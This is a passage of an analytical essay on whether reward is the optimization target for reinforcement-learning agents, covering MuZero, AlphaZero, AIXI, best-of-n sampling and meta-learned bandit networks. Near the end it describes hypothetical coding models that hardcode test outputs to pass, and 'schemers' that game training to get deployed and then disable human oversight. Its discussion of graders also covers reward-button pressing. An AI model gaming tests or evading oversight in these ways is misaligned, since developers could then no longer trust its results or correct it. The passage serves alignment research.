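MuZero extends AlphaZero's search to environments whose rules nobody supplies. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, train it to predict three things: the policy, the value and the immediate reward. For the reward, the training target is simply the reward that the agent observed. During a search, a simulation of $l$ steps evaluates the first move by

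$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r_l + \gamma^l v_l,$$

where every $r$ is a learned prediction and $v_l$ is the learned value of the last situation reached.

If MuZero had trained on the two doors, its predicted reward for opening the chest would settle near the average of 1.2. A one-step simulation of door B would give 0 plus a stored value of 1.2, and a two-step simulation would give 0 + 1.2 plus a value of 0. If the engineers then cut the chest to two coins, the two-step simulation would still give 1.2, because the predicted reward, like the stored value, was learned from old episodes. Searching deeper wouldn't help, and MuZero would keep choosing door B until new experience changed its parameters.

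When a simulation reaches the end of a board game, AlphaZero uses the rules to score it, but MuZero still uses its network's value estimate instead of the true result.

MuZero learns to predict the rewards it observes, so it is a signal planner wherever the signal and the intended reward differ. If it opened door C during training and the learning algorithm recorded a reward of 10, it would come to predict 10 for C and choose it. If it never opened C, it would guess the reward from whatever looked similar. AIXI would also have to guess, but it would weigh every program that fitted its history, and some of those programs would describe what the terminal does.

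It is also unclear how much MuZero's choices depend on search. Schrittwieser and colleagues varied the number of simulations after training. In Go, longer searches kept improving play, even at a hundred times the search time used in training. In 57 Atari games, the benefit was much smaller and levelled off at about 100 simulations. MuZero still did well there with a single simulation, when it chose actions from its policy network alone, without comparing predicted rewards. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. An agent with an explicit planner can therefore get most of its score from its trained policy.

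### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling applies the same rule to language models. The system generates $n$ answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing $n$, since generating more answers raises the expected reward but takes more computation.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly a quarter of the time, and a program can check the answers perfectly. With $n = 16$ sampled answers, the chance that at least one is correct is $1 - 0.75^{16}$, so the system's accuracy on that question rises from 25 to about 99 percent without any change to the model's parameters. If the engineers replace the checker with one that rewards short answers, the next output will be the shortest of the 16.

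The network writes each answer without seeing a score, and a separate piece of code picks the winner. Reward affects which answer the whole system chooses, but not how the network chooses each token. The system can select only answers that the network writes. If the network proposes "door C" in 1 percent of its answers, the proposal will appear in about 15 percent of batches of 16.

Best-of-n resembles a function planner because the current reward model scores the text before anything happens in the world. An answer gains no points for overwriting a register when carried out, unless the reward model happens to like such answers. It can, however, gain points from the reward model's mistakes. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, acknowledge theoretical work that finds best-of-n vulnerable to such reward hacking. They also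 prove that, under mild conditions, properly tuned best-of-n is optimal on a different measure, how often its answers win pairwise comparisons.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can push outputs in the same direction. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n asymptotically optimizes expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero on an objective with the same two terms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an optional further step after best-of-n, in which engineers fine-tune the model on the winning answers and repeat the process. Reward has then changed the model's parameters, so the model will tend to write high-scoring answers even when nobody ranks them.

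The table compares these algorithms with the policy-gradient methods. It considers only the rules that engineers wrote, not any planning that a network may have learned to do internally.

| Algorithm | Does reward change parameters? | Does reward enter the choice of action? | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE and PPO | Yes, in training | No | None at run time |
| Value iteration, known model | No, it fills in a table of values | Yes, through that table | True reward function, as the engineers wrote it |
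| AIXI | No, past rewards are evidence about the environment | Yes, as a sum of future rewards | Rewards predicted from past percepts |
| AlphaZero | Yes, in training | Yes, through the search | Mostly a learned value; the true result where a simulation ends the game |
| MuZero | Yes, in training | Yes, through the search | Learned reward predictions plus a learned value |
| Best-of-n | No, unless engineers train on the winners | Yes, in ranking finished answers | Usually a learned reward model; sometimes a true check |

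## Which meaning the exemption for planners relies on

AIXI picks every action by adding up predicted rewards, so it plainly pursues reward, and Turner has always allowed it as an exception to his thesis. Other planners are less clear-cut, and he has changed which ones he exempts. The exemption makes sense only if "optimization target" means what an agent pursues, and it depends on a decision rule that somebody wrote rather than on anything training did.

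### The wordings since 2022

In the July 2022 text of *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls AIXI "explicitly a reward-maximizer". He says it will always kill people and then wirehead forever, unless its reward function is something like a constant, in which case every action earns the same reward. He thinks this hardly matters for alignment in practice because, as far as he knows, no real intelligence trained by reinforcement learning approaches AIXI in the limit.

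The essay also discusses an exception that gets less attention, in which reward is guaranteed to become an agent's target. Turner's example is value iteration. Suppose that taking a drug would be hugely rewarding but the drug is on the other side of the world. Each pass of the algorithm carries some of that value one step closer to the agent, and after enough passes the agent sets off to get the drug. Turner argues that real agents don't meet the conditions of the theorems that guarantee this convergence, since an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

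That is a good reply for a robot that has to learn by trying things. It doesn't apply to value iteration with a complete model, because the model the engineers supplied already specifies the reward for taking the drug.

In August 2022, in a reply to Hubinger, Turner widened the exception from AIXI to other hardcoded planners, meaning systems with hand-written look-ahead. In September 2023, he added a note to the essay limiting its thesis to policy-gradient methods. This excludes planners, but he didn't claim in the note that the thesis is false of them.

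Turner later narrowed the exception. In a comment on an essay he published in March 2024, a critic, apparently the pseudonymous writer Gwern, mocked the thesis for treating AlphaZero as an annoying special case. Turner replied that he did not treat it as a special case, and that reward is not AlphaZero's optimization target either. He said he would agree that reward was the target if most of the system's "optimization power" came from searching directly on the reward signal.

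Turner made the same distinction in a separate thread, where Gwern quoted him as saying that some algorithms "do optimize the reward". Turner complained that the quotation was partial and that he had been discussing two specific algorithms, very different from the ones at issue. He seems to have meant tree search that scores the ends of its branches by reward, and full backwards induction, which works back from every possible ending. He again named AIXI as a system that optimizes reward and AlphaZero as one that, taken as a whole, doesn't.

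The August 2022 wording, on its natural reading, covers AlphaZero, which uses a search algorithm that engineers wrote by hand, but the later wording does not. Anyone who cites the exemption should therefore say whether it covers every hardcoded planner or only those that rely mainly on searching on reward itself.

### Putting each meaning into the sentence

People often shorten this to "reward is not the optimization target, except for explicit planners." Whether that is true depends on which meaning of "optimization target" is used.

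Under the selection reading, the sentence means that training does not use reward to decide how parameters change, except in explicit planners. The first half is false of REINFORCE and PPO, where reward directly scales the changes. The exception is wrong too. AIXI has no parameters for reward to adjust, and treats past rewards as evidence about which environment it is in. Value iteration fills in a table from a reward function that the engineers supply. Game results do help train AlphaZero's parameters, but reward also trains a policy-gradient agent's parameters, so this can't be what distinguishes AlphaZero.

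Under the goal reading, the claim is that a trained system does not aim at reward unless its written decision rule compares possible futures by reward. This is coherent, and anyone can check the exception by reading the rule. AIXI's formula, for example, includes the sum of future rewards. But the first half of the claim is a forecast about what networks learn, so the evidence for or against it has to come from trained networks.

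Turner's own test, based on what an agent would choose, separates two kinds of explicit planner. At the door to the reward register, a signal planner gives up real coins for a high number, while a function planner takes the coins. Both maximize something called reward each time they act, but only the signal planner is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

Turner's first claim, that agents will not come to value their reward *signal* intrinsically and primarily, therefore doesn't require an exemption for all "explicit planners". A planner that applies its present reward function doesn't value the signal, so it isn't a counterexample. AIXI does need an exemption, because its rewards arrive from outside and it has no other standard for judging possible futures.

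### What happens to the other claims

Turner's second claim is that reward is not a kind of utility function. He says the choice of algorithm should not matter here, "as long as it uses reward to compute local updates." A fixed planner doesn't meet that condition. AIXI compares whole futures by their total reward, which is how an agent would use a utility function. A planner with a fixed reward function does the same with predicted states of the world. The exemption therefore has to cover the second claim as well as the first, although Turner's remarks on AIXI concern only what it maximizes.

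Although AlphaZero meets the condition, the second claim still seems only half true of it. During training, the learning algorithm uses the result of a game to compute an error and update the network, which fits Turner's picture of reward as something that shapes the network. But when a simulation reaches the end of a game, the search also scores that ending as +1, 0 or −1 and averages the score with other estimates. The search treats an even chance of winning or losing as equally good as a certain draw, because both average 0. Assigning numbers to outcomes and ranking gambles by their average is the standard use of a utility function. The condition should be that an algorithm uses reward *only* to compute updates.

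The third claim, which Turner spelled out in 2025, holds up best. It denies that reward is the optimization target by definition. AIXI maximizes reward because it is defined to, but this doesn't imply that every system that learns from reward does the same. That would follow from a definition only if reinforcement-learning agents were defined as agents that optimize a reward signal, as Everitt and colleagues define them. Under that definition Turner's claim is false, but someone would still have to show that a given trained robot is such an agent.

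### AlphaZero as the hard case

All sides in the AlphaZero dispute agree that its search uses true results for positions where the game has ended and a network's estimates for all other positions, but they disagree about what this implies about its optimization target.

Turner thinks that training a system's estimates on reward doesn't necessarily make the whole system aim at reward. He suggests that it might instead aim at something that accompanied reward in the past, such as winning, capturing pieces "or something stranger". His test is how much of the system's optimization comes from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion, and he thinks that too little of AlphaZero's does.

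Gwern answers that AlphaZero expands the tree of possible games towards endings that a hardwired function scores as won or lost. With enough search, every branch would reach a true result, and errors in the network's estimates would no longer affect the outcome of the search. Gwern compares the network to a cache, which stores earlier results so that a program doesn't have to recompute them, but doesn't change what the program computes.

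A third commenter, apparently Steven Byrnes, notes that AlphaZero nearly always compares plans using its learned value function, and uses the true result only when the game is about to end. He therefore takes AlphaZero to be planning towards high learned value. He expects the same of any future planner with general intelligence. If such a planner had a vague idea for a new kind of microscope, a learned value function could easily score the idea, but he can't imagine a reward function outside the system that could.

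#### What the behaviour of game programs can settle

Gwern supports his position by pointing out that game programs using this kind of search give up pieces or territory to make victory safer when they are ahead, and take big risks when they are behind. Suppose one move in Go wins by 20 points with probability 0.90, and another wins by half a point with probability 0.97. If a win gives +1 and a loss −1, the expected reward is 0.80 for the first move and 0.94 for the second, so the program plays the second. A program that had come to pursue territory instead would play the first.

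This is good evidence against Turner's suggestion of capturing pieces, at least where the search has shown that a capture doesn't help. It isn't evidence against his suggestion of winning, because within the game a win and a reward of +1 are the same event. It doesn't support Gwern against Byrnes either, because a network that had accurately learned the probability of winning would also prefer the second move, even if the search never reached the end of a game.

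Reversing the scoring after training would separate winning from reward, but AlphaZero would then play towards checkmate early in a game and avoid it near the end. This would make it hard to assign a single target to the whole program.

#### Where each criterion runs out

Turner's criterion needs a way to measure "optimization power", and he doesn't provide one. Counting simulations won't do. Suppose AlphaZero runs 800 simulations, 500 through move X and 300 through move Y. Of those through X, 200 end in a won game, worth +1, and the other 300 stop at positions that the network estimates at 0.5. All 300 through Y stop at estimates of 0.6. The averages are

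$$\text{X: } \frac{200 \times 1 + 300 \times 0.5}{500} = 0.70 \qquad \text{Y: } 0.60$$

and AlphaZero plays X, the most visited move. Only a quarter of the simulations used a true result, which suggests that learned estimates did most of the work. But if the network had estimated those 200 endings at 0.5 as well, X would have averaged 0.50 and the search would have favoured Y. By that measure, the true results decided the move. Turner could choose either measure, but nothing in his exchange with Gwern says which.

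Gwern's criterion gives a clear answer when the program has the exact rules and could in principle search to the end. No computer can do that for chess, so the criterion describes what AlphaZero would do with far more time than it will ever have. Turner makes a similar objection to convergence theorems, but his reason, that no sensible agent would try everything, is weaker here because AlphaZero can try a disastrous move in simulation and lose only time. Simulation also lets a planner act on a prediction about something it has never experienced, as Gwern points out in the other thread.

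The criterion gives a different result for MuZero, because more search only adds more of its own learned predictions and doesn't bring it closer to the true reward.

Gwern has a second argument that would cover MuZero. He says reward is the primary target because the network's value estimates derive from it and the system eventually corrects them. But this is an argument about training. The habits of a policy trained by REINFORCE also derive from reward, and further training also tends to correct them. If deriving from reward in this way were enough to make reward a system's target, it would be the target of policy-gradient agents too, and planners would not be an exception. "Target" in this argument therefore means what training selects for, whereas in the argument about unlimited search it means something close to what the agent pursues.

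The comparison with a cache also supports Gwern less than it seems to. An ordinary cache returns answers that the function has already computed, but AlphaZero's network has to evaluate positions that no search has examined, and its errors can affect the move.

Byrnes's criterion avoids speculation about unlimited search, but it raises the question of when a prediction of reward becomes a target of its own. An agent that aims at anything in the future has to use some estimate of it. If someone picks the restaurant they expect to enjoy most, it would be odd to say they want a high expectation rather than a good meal. Another commenter in Byrnes's thread thought it fair to say that a planner optimizes for reward if its estimator is trained only to predict reward, setting aside the worry that the estimator might not learn what its designers intended.

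Byrnes keeps the two apart because a learned value function may never converge on the reward function in a world that keeps changing, where there are far too many actions to try and many are irreversible. In his example, a person who avoids an addictive drug also avoids the experience that might change their estimate of it, so the gap can last. AlphaZero doesn't face this obstacle in Go, because it can lose a million practice games and start again from an empty board. His argument is therefore much stronger for an agent in the world than for AlphaZero.

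The following table applies the three criteria to several systems. The last row is Q-learning, in which the agent takes the action with the highest learned estimate of return but doesn't search through predicted futures.

| System | Does most optimization come from search on reward? (Turner) | What would unlimited search maximize? (Gwern) | Which number compares the options? (Byrnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
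| AIXI | Yes | Predicted reward | Predicted reward |
| AlphaZero in the opening | No | The true result | Mostly learned value |
| AlphaZero near the end | Depends on the measure | The true result | True results and learned values |
| MuZero | Unclear, since it searches on learned rewards | Its own predictions | Learned rewards and learned value |
| Q-learning | No, it has no search | No answer | Learned value |

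Turner's 2023 scope note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods, and the exemption covers explicit planners. Q-learning is neither, although its written rule compares actions by estimated return. "Model-free" and "planner" describe how an algorithm works, and we can't tell from either label whether an agent aims at reward.

One commenter doubted that asking whether reward is the optimization target helps much, and compared it to asking whether a training algorithm converges. The answer depends on several factors and needn't be yes or no. This doubt seems right for AlphaZero. It is more informative to say that the program maximizes a learned estimate of the game's result, which search replaces with the true result where it can reach the end of the game. Turner, Gwern and Byrnes could all accept that description, and would use it to make the same predictions about what happens when somebody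 reverses the scoring.

### An exception about code

Whichever criterion one prefers, AIXI is exempt because of its decision rule, which its designer wrote. Engineers could exempt the trash robot in the same way, by writing a program that predicts how many button presses each plan would cause and picks the plan with the most. If the robot then drove past the trash to the button, it would be following that program. Its behavior wouldn't show whether rewarding a robot for binning trash tends to produce a robot that wants the button pressed.

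Suppose that engineers train a network with PPO, without writing a planner, and it reliably goes for the button even when this leaves the trash on the floor. That would be a counterexample to Turner's first claim even if the network had learned to plan, because the exemption for hardcoded planners covers only planning that somebody wrote. How often model-free training produces planners, and what those planners aim at, are questions about selection.

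The stamp-collecting thread shows how easily people confuse these cases. It began with a training scheme for 100 imaginary AIs that collect stamps, in which the 50 most successful periodically replace the others. One commenter, citing Turner's thesis, expected this to produce agents that repeat whatever behaviour had brought in stamps before, rather than stamp maximizers. Gwern replied that the thesis doesn't apply to model-based algorithms, and that AlphaZero still plans towards winning even if engineers use an evolutionary method to tune it.

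Gwern is right that tuning AlphaZero from outside leaves its search in place. But nobody had written a search for the stamp collectors, so they would have had to acquire one through selection, and whether they would was the point in dispute. A concession about planners that people write can't show that selection would produce one. Gwern's argument that forward-looking agents would outperform the others does bear on that question, but the exemption doesn't support it.

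The exemption gives Turner no support on that question either. He says that AIXI is not the limiting form of any real intelligence trained by reinforcement learning. That may be true, but it is a claim about where training leads, and putting AIXI in a separate category doesn't establish it. In the essay, Turner advises readers to be suspicious of any reasoning that assumes agents optimize reward, until something else supports it. The code of an explicitly programmed planner can supply that support, but somebody still has to find it for a trained network.

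### Whether the exemption leaves out the systems that matter

Gwern's larger complaint is that Turner analyses the least interesting part of reinforcement learning and sets aside the rest. He sarcastically objects to treating planners like AlphaZero as ignorable exceptions, since humans plan, reason and search, and superintelligences would too. He argues that model-free learning is only a first step, which evolution or engineers use when nothing smarter is available. He says that plenty of researchers already had model-based learning in mind in 1992, and he can't think of anyone who expected to reach general intelligence by model-free methods alone. If so, a thesis restricted to policy gradients has little bearing on the systems that people were worried about.

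In the March 2024 dispute, Turner denies ignoring planning, since he applies the thesis to AlphaZero and may be using "optimization target" differently from Gwern. In the stamp thread, he says that only the *analysis* in his post was limited to the model-free case, not the lesson. This fits the sentences he left in the essay about having considered a few model-based setups. It fits less well with his earlier defense of the essay, which Gwern had quoted, that it "addresses the model-free policy gradient setting". Gwern therefore had some excuse for treating that setting as the limit of the thesis.

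Turner's general warning that training on reward doesn't by itself show that a system aims at reward applies to planners of every kind. His main explanation of why the trash robot leaves the button alone is that past reward never reinforced thoughts about reward. That explanation doesn't cover a hand-coded planner that predicts the reward signal, because such a planner doesn't need that history. If its model predicts that pressing the button yields a large reward, it presses the button the first time it gets the chance. For AlphaZero, Turner argues separately that a learned value function may track something other than reward. This is the argument that Gwern and Byrnes dispute.

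Gwern's sarcasm also fails to distinguish planners whose decision rule someone wrote from planners whose decision rule nobody wrote. Humans are in the second group, which Turner doesn't exempt, and they are one of his main examples in *Reward is not the optimization target*. His current best guess is that people learn to care about things such as dogs through something like deep reinforcement learning, and then avoid wireheading because it would turn them into people who no longer cared. A superintelligence that learned to plan during training would also fall under the thesis, though Turner may be wrong about such a system.

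The complaint has more force against systems with written planners, and how much those systems matter depends on whether people build them. A participant in the March 2024 discussion explained sympathetically why researchers once reasoned about explicit reward optimizers. The best-known results of the mid-2010s came from Q-learning on video games and from AlphaGo and its successors, which all had a component that searched for actions with a high learned score. Many people expected future AI to work the same way. The participant thought this expectation had proved wrong by 2024, because nearly everyone was training the leading language models with variants of policy gradients.

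Another participant objected that people can dismiss any amount of present evidence by replying that future algorithms will be different and more dangerous. He added that the core of the most successful reinforcement-learning algorithms had changed little in over three decades. That is a fair warning against assuming that planners will take over, but it doesn't show that they won't. Engineers can add a hand-written search to a model trained with policy gradients, as they already do in best-of-n sampling. The thesis would then still be a claim about the network, while the exemption could apply to the code around it.

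## Whether selection by reward produces agents that pursue it

Policy-gradient training selects for high return, and Turner agrees. People who keep the two meanings of "optimization target" separate can still disagree about whether a network trained this way, with no planner written around it, will come to pursue reward. The answer depends on what training tends to produce.

### The evolution analogy

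The shortest argument for expecting reward-seekers is that we select agents for reward, so we will get agents that optimize reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls this step "locally invalid" and gives evolution as a counterexample. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an animal's success in spreading copies of its genes through its offspring or other relatives. Yet natural selection produced humans, who want food, company and sex, and often use contraception.

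A single counterexample refutes the claim that selection for a quantity always produces agents that pursue it, but it doesn't show how often selection does so. Turner allows for this, saying that the selection argument would be too weak to establish its conclusion even if reinforcement learning did train reward optimizers. Using evolution to predict the results of reinforcement learning requires an argument that the two processes are alike in the relevant way, and they may not be. Our distant ancestors had no concept of a gene, so selection could not strengthen thoughts about genetic fitness. A trash robot that starts from random parameters likewise has no concept of reward at first, but a language model has already learned about reward from text.

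Gwern draws a contrasting but compatible lesson from the same example. Evolution doesn't plan and has no model of the world, yet it produced people who plan how to win at Go. So it would also be a mistake to assume that if a training algorithm doesn't plan for reward, the policy it trains doesn't either.

Turner also gives a reason to expect agents that don't seek reward. He thinks training will first produce an agent that cares about something that accompanied reward, such as trash being in the bin. Once the agent is clever enough to understand the reward button, it will realize that pressing the button would train it to care about pressing, and that the trash would then stay on the floor. Because it wants the trash in the bin, it won't press the button. Turner thinks the same reasoning would hold for most goals an agent might learn.

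This assumes, conveniently, that the robot acquires a stable goal before it learns what the button does. The wish to protect its goal can also lead a robot to seek reward as a means, which Turner's first claim allows. If it wants to keep its interest in trash through further training, it has a reason to score well on whatever the engineers grade, like Carlsmith's widget engineer who wants to compose.

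### Where the grader and the task disagree

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, replied to Turner that selection does favour the pursuit of reward. He argued that a policy that picks actions because it expects them to earn reward will outscore one that just tries to do the task, whenever the two choose different actions. He considered this a strong reason to expect training to find the first kind of policy.

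Suppose the camera above the bin doesn't detect clear plastic, which makes up 30 percent of the trash, and the robot has time to bin ten items per episode. A robot that bins whatever is nearest earns an average reward of 7, while one that bins only what it predicts the camera will count earns 10. Policy-gradient updates move a policy towards higher expected return, so they favor the second robot's behavior if the policy can reach it by small steps.

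Turner had argued that selection gives reward-seekers no advantage over agents that just pick up a lot of trash, but he assumed "for simplicity" that the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches the goal. Christiano's argument is about cases where the agent gets reward without reaching the goal, or reaches the goal without getting reward. There are many such cases because real graders make mistakes.

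However, a third robot has learned to pass over clear plastic, and it also earns 10 without any idea of reward. Christiano's argument is therefore better evidence against a robot that faithfully does the task than for one that pursues reward. This changes if the grader has more flaws. If the camera also counts an item twice when it bounces and misses anything that lands in shadow, the third robot needs a separate habit for each flaw and has to learn each one by trial and error. A robot that pursues reward and understands cameras can work out all of these habits from that one aim. Christiano's argument is strongest for an agent that knows a lot about graders and faces many kinds of them, which fits a language model much better than a trash robot.

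It also requires a path of local updates that leads to a reward-pursuing policy. Training may never reach a policy that would earn more. As in the two-armed policy example, an update can give influence to a signal that the network already computes but doesn't yet use. If nothing in the network predicts reward, the updates have to build that prediction first, and by then habits about plastic may already earn all the available return.

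### What the agent never tries

Training may also never reinforce reward-seeking, because the agent may never try it. Value iteration selects the most rewarding option anywhere in an agent's model, but a robot that learns by trial has to come across that option first. Turner thinks real agents won't come across it. "Your learning algorithm doesn't force you to try drugs," he writes, and he expects that an AI's learning algorithm won't force it to try seizing its reward either.

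We can roughly estimate how much this can protect an agent. Suppose the robot presses the reward button in one episode out of a million, and training lasts 100,000 episodes. The chance that it ever presses is about 10 percent. If it does, the effect depends on the size of the reward. With REINFORCE, a step size of 1 and a single parameter that sets the odds of pressing, a reward of 1 multiplies those odds by about 2.7, and pressing stays extremely rare. A reward of 10 multiplies them by about 22,000. The robot then presses in about 2 percent of episodes, often enough for further training to make pressing common. PPO would increase the odds more slowly because of its clipping.

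A more capable agent can also avoid the experience on purpose, as people in Byrnes's example avoid an addictive drug, but only if it already understands the button and cares about something else. Until then, the protection comes from engineers who follow Turner's advice and keep the button out of reach, rather than from the agent's values.

The argument is weaker in simulation, where a fatal experiment only requires a restart. It is also weaker because engineers commonly add a bonus for unpredictable choices, which pushes a policy to try actions it would otherwise neglect. But the robot can't learn what a button does in a simulated room that doesn't have one.

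The argument also does little to answer Christiano. The camera misses clear plastic in ordinary episodes, so a robot can learn to aim at what the camera counts without ever doing anything dangerous. Training may still teach a robot to care about the grader even if limited exploration keeps it away from the button.

Turner doesn't claim that avoidance always works. Some people become addicts, and a few value reward very strongly. He considers these people the strongest remaining evidence that agents will value reward for its own sake, because he thinks humans are probably reinforcement-learning agents in the relevant ways.

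### Networks that respond to reward while frozen

Gwern has an objection that applies even to policy-gradient methods, the ones Turner's essay is limited to. He grants that reward is not the target of a network like the one-parameter policy, which keeps favouring the left arm after the payoff has moved.

Gwern then replaces it with a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, and gives the network the history of its rewards. Engineers train it in the same way, on arms that swap, then freeze its parameters and swap the arms again. The network pulls the wrong arm "say 5 times", gets no reward, and abruptly switches to the other one. Gwern concludes that a model-free algorithm has learned a model-based one, for which reward is the optimization target.

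His figure of five failures is illustrative, but it is reasonable. Suppose the good arm pays 80 percent of the time, the bad arm pays 20 percent, and the arms swap about once in 1,000 pulls. After a run of payouts, the probability that the arms have swapped is only about 0.1 percent. A failure is four times as likely on the bad arm, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 4. If we also allow for a new swap at each pull, the probability is about 30 percent after four failures in a row and 63 percent after five. An ideal gambler would therefore change arms after the fifth failure. If the arms swapped about once in 100 pulls, three failures would be enough.

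The example is based on *Learning to reinforcement learn*, in which Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on 20,000 episodes of a two-armed bandit problem. Each episode had new, randomly drawn payout probabilities for the arms and lasted 100 pulls. At every step the network received its last reward as an input, along with its last action and the number of the pull. The researchers then set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new episodes. It lost less reward to bad pulls than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed methods for such problems, but more than the Gittins index method, which is optimal here. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, chosen using half of the test episodes and scored on the other half.

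The arms in that experiment kept their probabilities for the whole episode, so the network had to find the better arm but did not have to detect a swap like the one in Gwern's story. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, performance fell to chance, which shows that the network had been using reward at run time. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) reported a similar design the same year, in which a slow reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the parameters and the network's changing activations carry out a fast one.

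Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues looked inside such networks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). They used a policy-gradient algorithm to train networks on two-armed bandit problems with 20 pulls per episode, and compared them with agents that make the best possible use of the evidence. Both lost essentially the same amount of reward to bad pulls.

Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of agent compute in a similar way. When each arm either gives a reward or doesn't, an ideal agent needs to remember only how often each arm has done so and how often it hasn't. They learned a mapping from the ideal agent's memory to the network's, and another in the opposite direction. The translated memories largely led to the right choices. But they often matched the other agent's actual memories no more closely after training than before, which the researchers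 suspect is a side effect of how recurrent networks store their inputs. The evidence that the agents compute in a similar way therefore comes mainly from their choices.

The network keeps track of the arms and acts in ways that bring high return on problems like those in its training, but this doesn't show that it pursues reward. An ideal agent for this problem can be a table that lists which arm to pull for each set of counts, and Mikulik and colleagues computed the optimal policy from values worked out in advance. A network that had learned such a table would behave in the same way without comparing predicted rewards when it acts. Gwern gives an even simpler substitute, a one-line rule that keeps the last arm if past rewards add up to enough and otherwise changes. He offers it to show that one can distil a planner that needs a lot of computation into a habit that needs little. It also shows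 that changing arms after a few failures doesn't prove that a network plans.

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes Bayes-optimal agents as choosing solely by expected return, which makes them neutral about risk. A modified training procedure in the same paper produced agents that were sensitive to risk, so training can also produce agents that care about more than expected return.

A further experiment could separate two meanings of "reward". In the design by Wang and colleagues, the learning algorithm receives one copy of each reward and the network receives another as an input. If engineers froze the network and reversed only its input copy, the worse arm would show more 1s, and the network should settle on that arm because the number it sees is its only guide. If they instead kept the input reversed throughout a new round of training, the network should learn to favour the arm that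 shows more 0s. Such a network follows the displayed number because the number was good evidence about the arms, and it is harder to say that it values the number for its own sake. Turner's choice between reward and a finished task can't settle this, because in a two-armed problem the payout is the whole task.

Gwern is still right that limiting Turner's thesis to policy-gradient training doesn't rule out policies that track reward and adapt to it with their parameters frozen. How far this applies to language models depends on what they can observe. R1-Zero's prompt contained no rewards, but a coding agent that runs the tests and reads how many passed sees something very close to its reward during an episode. Gwern adds that if an input showed which arm gave reward, a network would learn to use it and could switch arms without failing first. A coding agent that can read the grader's instructions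 has such an input.

### Plans about boxes

It is unclear whether the two-armed networks plan. The evidence of planning is much better for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid until each is on a marked square. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied DRC, a model-free agent with no hand-written search procedure. They looked for concepts useful for planning in the network's activations, then traced how the network formed plans from them. Intervening on these plans inside the network changed the agent's moves. The plans emerged in training at the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computing time before a move. They found that the learned procedure strongly resembles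 a search that runs forwards and backwards at once, along many routes in parallel. They call their results the first mechanistic evidence that model-free agents can learn to plan.

Model-free training can thus produce a planner, which answers part of the question that the exemption for written planners left open. But this doesn't establish that the planner aims at reward. A backward search has to start from some end point, and the natural end points in Sokoban are the marked squares. A plan for which way to push each box would be about boxes and squares, and it could guide the agent well even if nothing in the network represented reward.

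As with the trash robot, researchers could tell whether the agent aims to solve the puzzle or to get reward only in situations where solving the puzzle earns nothing, or where reward comes without solving it. If the agent still planned to move boxes onto marked squares, it would be the kind of agent Turner expects, one that plans skilfully for something that used to accompany reward.

### Agents that already know what reward is

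In 2022 Turner responded to the worry about early reward-seeking with the example of a robot that puts trash away in a blue room. He saw no more reason to expect the robot to come to think about reward than to expect it to come to think "if putting this away will lead to the wall being blue, then grab it".

This reply is fair for a robot that has no prior training and works in one room. It is weaker for an agent with many tasks, because the walls change from task to task while reward accompanies success in all of them. It fails for language models, which have been trained on textbooks about reinforcement learning and arguments about AIs that seek reward. Turner admitted in the essay that he hadn't yet analysed what pretraining changes. He later conceded that reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that a model already has.

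By 2025 Turner was also concerned that a model may learn from its training text the stereotype that smart AIs always try to get reward. If the model then comes to see itself as a smart AI, it may act out the stereotype. Reward-seeking of this kind would have little to do with selection, since the motive would come from what people wrote. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce them spontaneously.

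Pretraining also gives a language model concepts that compete with reward, such as helping a user, passing an exam, pleasing an examiner and looking competent. Any of these may be active while the model writes an answer that earns reward, and a training update could reinforce any of them. Having learned the concept of reward in pretraining removes one obstacle to reward-seeking, but doesn't make it the most likely result.

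Someone can accept Turner's point that reward is not by definition the target and still expect a good deal of reward-seeking. Olli Järviniemi wrote an admiring review of Turner's essay, withdrew the review, and later reinstated it with a clarification. He still agrees with the point about definitions, but he thinks various forms of reward-seeking behaviour are very likely and is unsure how strategic they will become.

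### The behavioral selection model

If many motives produce the same behaviour in training, predicting an AI's motives requires some account of which ones survive. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, introduced one in December 2025 as "the behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations". Its units are cognitive patterns, which are pieces of computation that affect what an AI does, such as a drive, a habit or a line of reasoning. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes drawing a graph of the possible consequences of a pattern's actions during training, including whether the pattern still influences the AI in deployment, when people put it to use. The patterns to expect are those whose actions do most to bring about their own survival.

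Three kinds of patterns do well by this measure. A coding model, for example, might be rewarded in training for passing tests, some of which it can pass by hardcoding the expected outputs.

- A *fitness-seeker* wants to survive selection, or wants something just before it in the graph, such as reward. It hardcodes the outputs because this raises its score.
- A *schemer* wants something that it can get only later, such as power. It hardcodes the outputs so that training will leave its goal alone and people will deploy it.
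- A *kludge* is a bundle of narrower drives that together score well. It hardcodes the outputs because it has acquired a taste for doing so, perhaps along with a taste for flattering users.

All three behave alike in training but can behave very differently afterwards. The schemer might try to disable human oversight. The kludge is unlikely to pursue strategies very different from those it practised.

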